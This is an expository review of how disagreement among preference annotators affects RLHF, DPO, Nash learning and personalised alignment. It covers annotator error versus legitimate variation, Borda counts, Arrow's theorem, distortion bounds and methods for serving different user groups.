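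Language models used as judges also tend to pick a winner when annotators disagree. In MultiPref, a judge using a standard prompt picked a winner in 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 76% of those where they strongly disagreed. When annotators were split between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge favoured the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model trained to decline doubtful requests may therefore score lower for refusals that some annotators preferred.

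### When both responses are acceptable

Annotators comparing two responses have to choose one even when they would be happy with either, so they can disagree without objecting to each other's choice. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this forced choice by asking participants to mark each response acceptable or not, with a short reason. They used 107 prompts about Malaysian life, with three responses to each, and three of their 20 Malaysian participants judged the responses to each prompt.

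For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority approval. Chua and colleagues give the date of Malaysia's independence as an example of how this can happen. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. People in Sabah might reasonably give the later date.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of such local differences than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted the same share at random, at least two responses would have won majority approval on about 80% of prompts. The figure mainly reflects how readily people accepted responses, so the evidence for distinct local viewpoints comes from their written reasons. The study does show that a forced choice would have produced a single winner for many prompts where most people accepted two or three responses.

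### Who rates responses differently

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, looked for differences between social groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

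Men rated responses as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 41% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, a model for ranked answers, so they probably refer to odds. If so, men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, which is usually a much smaller gap than an 18% difference in average ratings.

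People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's α for toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Knowing an annotator's gender or politics would therefore help only a little in predicting their rating.

Ali and colleagues also report that ratings of the same response differed in 85% of cases. But they counted any difference, even "agree" against "strongly agree". By that measure, three people choosing at random on a five-point scale would differ 96% of the time.

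The findings may not carry over to preference pairs about everyday subjects. The prompts were chosen for their connection with gender, and several came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. People also rated responses one at a time. A man who rates every response as slightly less toxic than a woman does may still choose the same response as her when comparing two.

### Mistakes to average away

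On one view, each pair has a better response, and annotators disagree when some of them fail to pick it. This view fits questions with a correct answer. For example, Anthropic's annotators often preferred responses with links that didn't work. If one annotator tries such a link and another assumes it works, they disagree because only one of them checked, not because their values differ.

More judgements can remove such mistakes if annotators make them independently. If every annotator is right 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised annotators' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Extra judgements don't help with mistakes that most annotators share, such as trusting a convincing but false link.

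Plenty of evidence shows that annotators make mistakes. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their initial recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that people often score similar prompts inconsistently. When OpenAI's researchers discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that many of their initial disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked something.

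On this view, data with low agreement can still be useful. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* notes that earlier projects had trained better models from judgements with similarly low agreement. Training on many pairs can average out random mistakes even if each pair has only one label.

### Information about people

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that much disagreement isn't error. They reserve "error" for labels with an invalid cause, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. They use "human label variation" for the remaining, legitimate differences, which arise because a task is ambiguous or people value different things.

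One example comes from a task that researchers once considered objective. A hundred people read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves too. Eighty-two said it follows, one said it conflicts, and 17 said neither. The answer depends on how closely a reader connects electronics with technology in general, so more careful reading wouldn't necessarily settle the disagreement.

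Researchers in language processing first treated variation in annotators' judgements as noise to remove, then as a signal that could improve their models. Xu and colleagues want developers to treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They argue that a preference dataset should preserve differences between people because it is supposed to represent those people, whether or not this improves a model's test scores. They recommend choosing annotators as carefully as survey researchers choose respondents, and publishing each annotator's judgements.

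A common objection to keeping a record of disagreement is that a model must eventually give one response. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding decision by majority vote but also records dissenting opinions. Later developers could use a minority's choices the way later judges can use a dissent.

This is a good argument for keeping the individual judgements, but a developer still has to decide which of them to respect. A dissenting judgement may reflect a minority view, or the annotator may have clicked the wrong button. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reliably separating mistakes from legitimate variation remains difficult.

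### What can tell them apart

An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether annotators made mistakes or have different preferences. Suppose annotators compare short responses with long ones and agree 73% of the time. Perhaps they all prefer short responses, but each picks the long one by mistake in 16% of pairs. Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, and 16% of annotators always prefer long responses while the rest always prefer short ones. In both cases, the chance that two annotators agree is 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73.

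If each pair has one label and no record of who gave it, the two datasets look identical, because 84% of the chosen responses in both are short. Collecting three labels for each pair and taking the majority doesn't distinguish them either, because the short response wins 93% of the time in both. The improvement that Stiennon and colleagues got from three labels is therefore what one would expect whether the disagreement came from random mistakes or from a consistent minority.

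Asking the same people again would reveal the difference. Annotators who make random mistakes would repeat their choice only 73% of the time, while those who prefer long responses would always choose the long one. Recording an identifier for each annotator would help even without repeated questions, because the people who prefer long responses would choose them in pair after pair.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented mental health prompts on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about responses on psychosis, suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage, and least about responses on ADHD.

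One quality the psychiatrists rated was whether a response made clear the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. Of the 170 responses that a second psychiatrist rated 4, the first rated 163 a 2. Random slips would not produce such a regular pattern. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a response earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

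Clearer instructions could have made these two agree, for example by requiring the reminder. But that would have settled the question in favour of the stricter psychiatrist without showing that the other was wrong. The study had only three raters, and they scored responses rather than choosing between them. The stricter psychiatrist gave almost every response the same mark for this quality, so the disagreement might largely disappear if the raters compared two responses instead.

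Annotators' written reasons can show that someone misread the prompt or that two people wanted different things, but someone who chose carelessly can come up with a sensible reason afterwards. Xu and colleagues cite work in which annotators' explanations helped to interpret disagreements but did not fully separate the errors from the rest. Discussion has a similar weakness, because OpenAI's researchers may have reached 95% agreement partly by persuading one another.

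Disagreement isn't entirely random, since men's and women's ratings differ consistently. Ali and colleagues found that this difference carried over to trained models, with those trained on women's ratings writing slightly less toxic responses than those trained on men's. But most of the disagreement was between annotators in the same group, and comparing groups can't show how much of that was error.

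Another of their experiments gives ambiguous support for keeping disagreement. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.229 for average ratings and 0.158 for majority votes. They take the advantage over majority votes as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging did almost as well, and it is what someone who regarded disagreement as noise would recommend. Majority votes may have done worse because they discard how strong people's ratings were.

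Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair because they wanted to label as many pairs as possible. Collecting several judgements of every pair would be expensive, but a developer could learn a lot from doing so for a sample. OpenAI already gave its annotators a shared pool of questions. Asking the same people some of those questions again a few weeks later, and asking for reasons when they disagreed, would cost little compared with the rest of the dataset.

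## What does training do when people disagree?

Suppose 100 users compare two replies to the woman whose sister has lost her job. Response A explains how to claim unemployment benefit, and response B offers sympathy. Eighty users slightly prefer B. Utility measures how much a person values a response, and for each of these users B's utility is 0.1 higher than A's. The other twenty have been short of money themselves and strongly prefer A, with a utility 1.0 higher than B's. Everyone picks the response they prefer.

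If 20 of 100 people prefer A by 1.0 units of utility and the other 80 prefer B by 0.1, A's average utility is 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 higher than B's. But the preference pairs record only which one each person chose. The best fit to those choices sets A's score minus B's to ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the reward model scores B higher.

Training the policy then widens the gap. If the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives these shares:

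| β | Odds of A against B | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.00000095 | About one in a million |

At β = 1, A's probability equals the proportion of users who chose it, but only because the reference model gave the responses equal probabilities. At β = 0.1, the response with the higher average utility has almost no probability. DPO has the same solution in theory, so it has the same problem.

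Collecting more judgements of each pair can put A's score further behind. Majority verdicts improved agreement in OpenAI's summarisation work, but in this example a majority of three randomly chosen users would prefer A only 10% of the time, widening the score difference from −1.39 to −2.15. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that training on majority verdicts follows the Copeland voting rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority.

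The argument that B shouldn't win depends on comparing one person's 0.1 with another person's 1.0. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless could regard the result as an ordinary vote that B won by 80 to 20. Much of the research on this problem relies on such comparisons, because it evaluates training methods by the average utility they produce.

### Hidden context

A reward model might do better if its input showed which users were short of money. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes anything that influenced a choice but isn't in the model's input.

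Their example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

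Besides the annotator's identity, hidden context includes the date of a choice and passing mistakes. For a reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF, it also includes whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harm.

### Why pooled choices give a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what the Bradley-Terry model does with hidden context. Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of responses, and the reward model can give each response any score. The scores then rank the responses to a prompt by their Borda count:

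Borda count of y = average of P(y over z), over the other responses z

A response's Borda count ranges from 0, if it always loses, to 1, if people choose it over every alternative.

1. At the lowest possible loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss.
2. For response y, this means that the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) equals the average of P(y over z). In other words, the model predicts the right average win rate for each response, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.
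3. If a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the predicted average win rate is the same increasing function of the score for every response. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

With only A and B, ranking by Borda count is the same as majority voting. With more responses, it favours those that do fairly well against all the others. That can produce a sensible compromise, but Halpern and colleagues mention a standard criticism that bland options beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

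Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe how the Borda count leaves out the strength of a preference. A response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's individual rankings of the possible responses. If a student prefers information about the grant to 90% of the other possible responses, that response counts as 0.9 in the average, whether the information would be mildly interesting or would let the student go to college.

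Pooling people's preferences still ranks responses by average utility if hidden context only adds independent noise to each response's average, drawn from the same distribution for every response. Careless slips may come close to meeting this condition, but it fails when a grant matters enormously to a few students and hardly at all to the rest.

When the condition fails, the ranking can be wrong even if the majority picks the response with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. Fitting a model to people's actual utilities would recover it, but a developer has only the numbers people report, and people use rating scales differently.

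### Duplicates and dishonest choices

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds four clumsier paraphrases of A. Everyone prefers the original A to the paraphrases, the eighty prefer B to all five versions, and the twenty prefer all five to B. A now wins 20% of its comparisons with B and 100% of those with the paraphrases, for an average of 84%. B wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the five, so A now ranks above B, although nobody has changed their preference between the two.

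The twenty could get the same result by lying. Suppose everyone dislikes the four extra responses. If people choose honestly, B stays well ahead, but if the twenty pretend to prefer each of the four to B, they bring B's average down to 80%.

| Responses compared | A's Borda count | B's Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A, B and four paraphrases of A | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| A, B and four bad responses, honest choices | 0.84 | 0.96 |
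| A, B and four bad responses, the twenty lie | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, though this doesn't show that they do. A paid annotator who kept choosing bad responses would risk failing the agreement checks that many projects use, and would usually gain little from the finished model. Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena seem more vulnerable to misreporting, since a company can benefit from a higher ranking for its model.

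Duplicates are the more common problem because language models produce them constantly. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. Many paraphrases together then count for little more than one response, and adding a near-copy has little effect on the other scores. The developer still has to choose a measure of similarity, and two texts with nearly the same wording may differ in one important word.

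### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can do everything one might want. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Such a rule can't meet all of these conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- **Independence:** the order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
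- **No dictator:** no one person's ranking always decides the result.

A Borda count fails the independence condition, as the four paraphrases of A show. Any other way of ranking responses from people's rankings must also fail at least one condition, so a better loss function can't remove the problem entirely.

But Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that alignment with many people is impossible. With only two responses, majority voting meets all three conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use the strength of preferences. If utilities are comparable between people, ranking by average utility meets versions of all three conditions. A policy that sometimes writes A and otherwise writes B isn't a ranking, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it, although other theorems limit what such mixtures can do. Some rules are also better than others, since they can fail in different situations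 and with different consequences.

If every annotator prefers one response to another, a Borda count scores it higher, but a real reward model may not. The model uses the same weights to score every response, so a change that improves its fit to one comparison may worsen its fit to another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof for reward models that add up fixed features of a response. With the Bradley-Terry loss and many similar ones, such a model can score a response lower than another even when every annotator prefers it. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

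### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much damage disagreement can do. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average utility, while a method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of it.

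They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes choices according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(a user chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ(κ · [u(y₁) − u(y₂)])

Here u is that user's utility, and κ is choice sharpness, which measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. RLHF still fits one set of scores to everyone.

To put the earlier example on this scale, let the twenty value A at 1 and B at 0, and let the eighty value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.08 for B, so a policy that always writes B gets only 1/2.5 of what was possible. How often A wins depends on κ:

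| κ | The eighty choose B | The twenty choose A | A wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 53% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | Almost 100% | 42% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Comparisons can reveal more about users' preferences if people sometimes choose the response they value less. Users with a weak preference do this often, so their choices partly cancel out, while users with a strong preference rarely do. The win rates therefore contain some information about how much people care, which they would not if nobody made mistakes.

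At κ = 5, A and B are almost exactly tied. With a few changes, this example becomes Gölz and colleagues' proof that some loss is unavoidable.

1. Reduce the minority from 20% to 19.9% of users, so that A and B each win exactly half the time.
2. Add many more responses that every user values exactly as much as B. Every comparison is now a fair coin toss, whichever two responses it involves.
3. The data would look the same if any other response had been the minority's favourite. No method can find A except by guessing, and with enough responses the guess will almost always be wrong.
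4. A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of every other response, so the method loses roughly that factor.

The loss becomes slightly larger if the majority's preference is even weaker and the minority is resized to keep the tie. In the limit, the distortion of any method is at least

(κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

which is about 2.5 at κ = 5. The formula compares two slopes of the logistic function. For very small differences in utility, the probability of a choice rises by κ/4, or 1.25, per unit of utility. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it rises by only 0.49. Choices therefore give weak preferences about 2.5 times as much influence, for their size, as the strongest ones.

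This limit holds for every method if each user makes one comparison. A method that linked several choices by the same person might do better, but the limit still applies to RLHF. Gölz and colleagues regard the limit as tolerable. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

Training could also aim for goals other than average utility, such as equality. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. If each person makes only one comparison, we can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is strongly divided, since both would split their choices evenly.

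### RLHF and DPO compared with the limit

Without a KL penalty, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that in that case RLHF's distortion always exceeds the unavoidable limit but is at most the square of that limit, or about 6.4 at κ = 5. For large κ, RLHF's distortion is at least roughly κ, twice the limit.

The worst case is much worse when the policy has to stay near a reference model. Suppose most comparisons involve a response Z that the reference model almost never writes. The scores of two other responses, X and Y, then depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z. A tiny minority loves Y, while most people find X modestly useful but like Z far more. Y can beat Z slightly more often than X does and get a higher score than X, although X has far higher average utility. The policy can't move far enough from the reference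 model to write Z, so it writes Y. In examples like this, distortion grows exponentially with κ. DPO does no better, because in this analysis it reaches the same solution as RLHF.

A later result is more favourable to RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the compared responses and the reference model. It analysed a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores before training the policy. If the compared responses come from the reference model, this version's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Otherwise, the loss depends on the size of the mismatch, and the paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

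Existing datasets differ a great deal in how closely their responses resemble those of the model being trained. Most of the responses compared for InstructGPT came from models much like its reference model, whereas a developer who trains a new model on HelpSteer3-Preference, whose responses came from 17 models, may have a larger mismatch. The origin of the responses may therefore matter as much as the choice of training method, which is another reason to collect comparisons of the current model's own responses.

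### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback uses a model that predicts which of two responses people would choose, instead of giving each response a single score. It searches for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other allowed policy. In practice, developers train the policy against versions of itself. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

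RLHF and Nash learning differ most clearly when preferences run in a circle. Suppose a third of users rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves their probabilities unchanged from the reference model. Without a KL penalty, a model trained with Nash learning produces each response a third of the time. If one response instead beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), the model always produces that response.

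Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning reaches the best possible distortion regardless of the reference model or how the developer chose the pairs. For the proof, let U be average utility and ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ be the average slope of the logistic function between 0 and κ.

1. The policy with the highest average utility is one of the allowed opponents, so the Nash policy wins at least half the time against it.
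2. The shape of the logistic function limits how often one policy can beat another: its win rate minus ½ is at most κ · [¼ · U(first policy) − ℓ · U(second policy)].
3. Taking the Nash policy as the first and the best policy as the second, this quantity can't be negative. So U(best) / U(Nash) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the unavoidable limit above.

The corresponding proof for RLHF without a KL penalty must use the inequality in step 2 twice, so its upper bound is the square.

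But in the original example, Nash learning without a KL penalty still trains the model to always write B, because B beats A by 80 to 20 when everyone reliably picks their favourite. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about an almost even split in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. If slightly more than half of users prefer one of two responses, both RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty train the model to always give that response, so a tiny change in opinion can reverse the result. Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee weakens as κ rises and disappears when people never make mistakes.

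### Giving each group a share

Kim and colleagues propose instead that a response should appear roughly as often as it is someone's favourite. Their method finds each response's lowest win rate against any other response. The share of users whose favourite it is can't be higher than this, because those users would choose it in every comparison. The policy then produces each response in proportion to its lowest win rate. In the example, it produces A 20% of the time and B 80%.

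This is fairer to the minority than always writing B, but it doesn't maximise average utility, which is 0.104 for the mixture, 0.08 for always writing B and 0.2 for always writing A. The policy also has no information about who wants A, so each of the twenty people who do gets it only a fifth of the time, as often as the people who would rather have B.

Comparisons don't fully reveal how many people have each response as their favourite, so a method can't always match those proportions exactly. With ten responses, no method can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues' method limits what people can gain by lying, so a group that makes up 20% of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above 60%. They also proved that guaranteeing each group a share is incompatible with always choosing a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority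 prefers to each alternative, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

One experiment tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Policies trained with RLHF and Nash learning beat a random recommendation 78% and 77% of the time, respectively, but gave some viewers' favourite films zero probability. The proportional method gave every group at least 49% of its proportional share, but beat a random recommendation only 60% of the time. Groups that misreported their preferences raised their favourite film's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF and 1 point under Nash learning.

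The results for language models were less clear. In a test with simulated people and their favourite colours, the proportional method gave the worst-served group 9% of its share, while DPO gave it almost nothing. When GPT-4.1 simulated people with different levels of expertise, the worst-served group got 14% of its share with the proportional method and 13% with DPO.

*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes another method, which learns several reward functions instead of one. They are learned so that the fraction scoring each response higher matches the fraction of annotators who chose it. For the sister's text, one in five reward functions would score A higher. A developer could then train a policy for each function and pick one at random, or show users more than one response. The method keeps the 80 to 20 split without needing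 to know who made each choice, but it reveals no more than other methods about how strongly the twenty feel.

### Guarantees for every group

A policy that uses information about its users can do better than any fixed mixture. If it gave A to the twenty and B to the eighty, average utility would be 0.28, compared with 0.2 for the best single response. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method for cases where the developer has listed the groups in advance and knows each user's group.

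Training separately for each group is harder when groups overlap, because a user who is both a parent and over 60 still gets only one response. The method keeps a separate policy for each group and combines those that apply to the current user. After each comparison, it updates the policy and weight of every group the user belongs to. With enough data, every group gets a guarantee at least as strong as the one Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but very small groups still need many more comparisons.

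Brodkey and colleagues tried this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated choice from each person in the training data. They looked at groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise, and measured the distortion for whichever group did worst. It averaged 1.08 for their method and 1.28 for Nash learning. An untrained policy that served the coffees at random scored 1.12. Nash learning, which trains one policy for everyone, therefore left the worst-off group further from its best option than no training did, even though it raised average utility.

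These are real people's ratings, but choosing among four coffees is much easier than writing a response. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst group's distortion was 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for Nash learning. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their preferences were unusual, so the advantage may be smaller for other groups.

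### Scores that record disagreement

Developers often don't know what the relevant groups are. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest at least finding out where people disagree, by having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, each response has an average score m and a spread s, and the predicted chance that someone chooses y₁ over y₂ is

Φ( [m(y₁) − m(y₂)] / √[s(y₁)² + s(y₂)²] )

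where Φ is the cumulative probability of a normal distribution. Another version divides the range of scores into steps and gives each step a probability. The spread represents hidden context, so it doesn't shrink to nothing as the dataset grows.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF without labels showing which choices were about helpfulness and which were about harm. In a model trained on both kinds, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores, and the rest was attributed to hidden context. These differences explained more of the variation in models trained on only one kind, 89% for helpfulness and 77% for harm, so the method had detected that the combined data mixed two standards.

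They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. For each prompt, the reward models scored one safe response and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Training choices | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Single score | Harm | 4% | 50% |
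| Single score | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Distribution in steps, using the average | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Distribution in steps, using the lowest 1% | Both | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its predicted range of scores, which penalises responses that are excellent by one standard and terrible by the other. Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, and using its average was worse than using a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models, so a chatbot trained on these scores may not resist jailbreaks equally well.

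This kind of caution suits safety, where it is often right to avoid a response that some people condemn. It is less suited to the text to the sister, where a response that helps twenty people a great deal could lose because the other eighty mildly dislike it. A wide spread would show the developer that people disagree, but the developer would still have to find out how much the response matters to each side.

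### The case for one shared policy

Sometimes people's preferences should not change the response. Suppose response A had instead told diabetics that they could replace their insulin with a herbal tea, and twenty users strongly wanted to hear this because they wanted to be well and mistakenly believed the tea would work. A could then have the higher reported utility, and a proportional policy would recommend the tea to one user in five.

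These averages also create a safety problem because they count only the user's utility. If a user asks for help stalking someone, they leave out the harm to the victim. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, even though weighing strong preferences properly would have helped the students who needed grants. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting responses to each user may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

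*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* offers a way to decide when one policy is enough. It argues that RLHF works well when the target is well defined, but that building one objective into a model has drawbacks when different situations call for different objectives. Factual accuracy is a fairly stable target, but the right amount of sympathy in a text message depends on the situation.

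This is a good argument for having some shared rules, but it gives little reason to find them by pooling everyone's choices. The HH-RLHF experiment shows the risk of pooling. A single score trained on both kinds of choice ranked the harmful response higher almost seven times as often as one trained on harm alone. A developer could instead set separate limits on falsehood and harm, and let responses vary within them. People would still disagree about where to set them. In MultiPref, annotators disagreed about whether a model should describe ways of physically disciplining a pet, and someone has to settle that question before the model can follow a shared rule.

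## Can the data be used to serve different users?

An assistant that gave advice about benefits to the twenty users who need money, and gave sympathy to the other eighty, would do better than one that gave everyone the same response. To build it, a developer has to know that the two groups exist and which group each user belongs to, but ordinary preference pairs don't include this information.

### Populations that produce the same data

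If each person makes one anonymous choice, and response A (the benefit advice) ties with response B (the sympathy), the stored pairs look the same whether half the people always want A and half always want B, or everyone is undecided. The same was true of the annotators who compared short and long responses. The difference matters because a personalised assistant would please everyone in the divided population but achieve nothing in the undecided one.

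More varied pairs don't help if each person still makes only one choice. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) proved this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, using a population whose two halves have exactly opposite tastes. For example, a response's value to a person might be w times the amount of practical advice in it, with w = 2 for half the people and w = −2 for the rest. If one response contains one unit more advice than another, the first half choose it with probability σ(2) = 0.88 and the others with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. The average is 0.5 for this and every other pair, because σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1. People who don't care about advice (w = 0) would produce the same data.

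Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a further possibility, that some people have no preference and pick at random because the form demands an answer. Their results apply to uneven splits too. Here are three populations that would each give the 80 to 20 result from the earlier example:

| Population | B wins | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Would decline to choose |
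|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% always want B, 20% always want A | 80% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone picks B four times in five | 80% | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 60% always want B, 40% don't mind | 80% | 32% | 20% | 40% |

In the last population, nobody wants A, so a version built for the apparent minority would have no users.

Anonymous choices can reveal only the first two columns of figures. Asking the same people again adds the third, and letting them decline to choose adds the fourth. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the gap between the two disagreement rates measures lasting differences between people. It equals half the variance in people's average answers, if B counts as 1 and A as −1. The gap is 32 points in the divided population, 0 in the one where everyone wavers, and 12 in the one where many don't mind.

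They also simulated a developer deciding, for each pair, whether to average out noise, personalise, or ask for more information. With 512 ordinary choices per pair, the simulated developer did little better than guessing. Adding up to 64 repeated questions and 64 questions with the option to decline made the decisions reliable, but neither addition was enough alone. The proof assumes that, given a person's lasting taste, their second answer is independent of their first. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, their preferences will look more stable than they are.

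### Why three responses reveal more than two

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend an easier way to detect a divided population, by showing each person three responses and asking for a favourite. For the people with opposite tastes in the earlier example, the responses could contain little, some and a lot of practical advice, spaced one unit apart.

| Who chooses | Little advice | Some | A lot |
|---|---|---|---|
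| People who want advice (w = 2) | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| People who dislike it (w = −2) | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Both halves together | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| People who don't care (w = 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Both populations split evenly on every two-way comparison among these responses. The three-way choice distinguishes the populations, because people with strong tastes in either direction rarely pick the middle response.

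Economists proved in 2012 that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of tastes in a population. Each person only needs to pick a favourite once, provided the number of people is unlimited. The theorem assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response, that the responses vary in every one of those features, and that the responses someone sees don't depend on their tastes. Language models tend to write near-identical candidate responses, which don't meet the condition on variety.

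Some existing data already have the right form for serving different users, because each person compared more than two responses at once. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses, and the people in the five-country survey picked one of four. Training loses the extra information if it splits each ranking or choice into pairs and treats the pairs as unrelated.

Even a developer who knows how tastes are distributed across a population needs several choices from each user to learn that user's tastes. The developer might know that 20% of people want practical advice without knowing whether a particular user is one of them. Chidambaram and colleagues note that choices between two responses are enough if they are numerous and varied enough, but the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward model. A model with 1,000 features would need at least 1,000 suitably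 different pairs from each person, unless it could use information from other people.

One experiment tested the advantage of three-way choices over pairs on simulated people, who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. For the two opposite personalities, the best trained model correctly predicted 58% of choices after training on three-way data, compared with 52% and 55% after training on pairs. For the third personality, three-way data did slightly worse, at 63% against 65%. Models trained with the personalities known reached 71 to 77%, so the advantage that a theorem establishes for unlimited data was only modest with a limited amount.

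### What a little information about annotators buys

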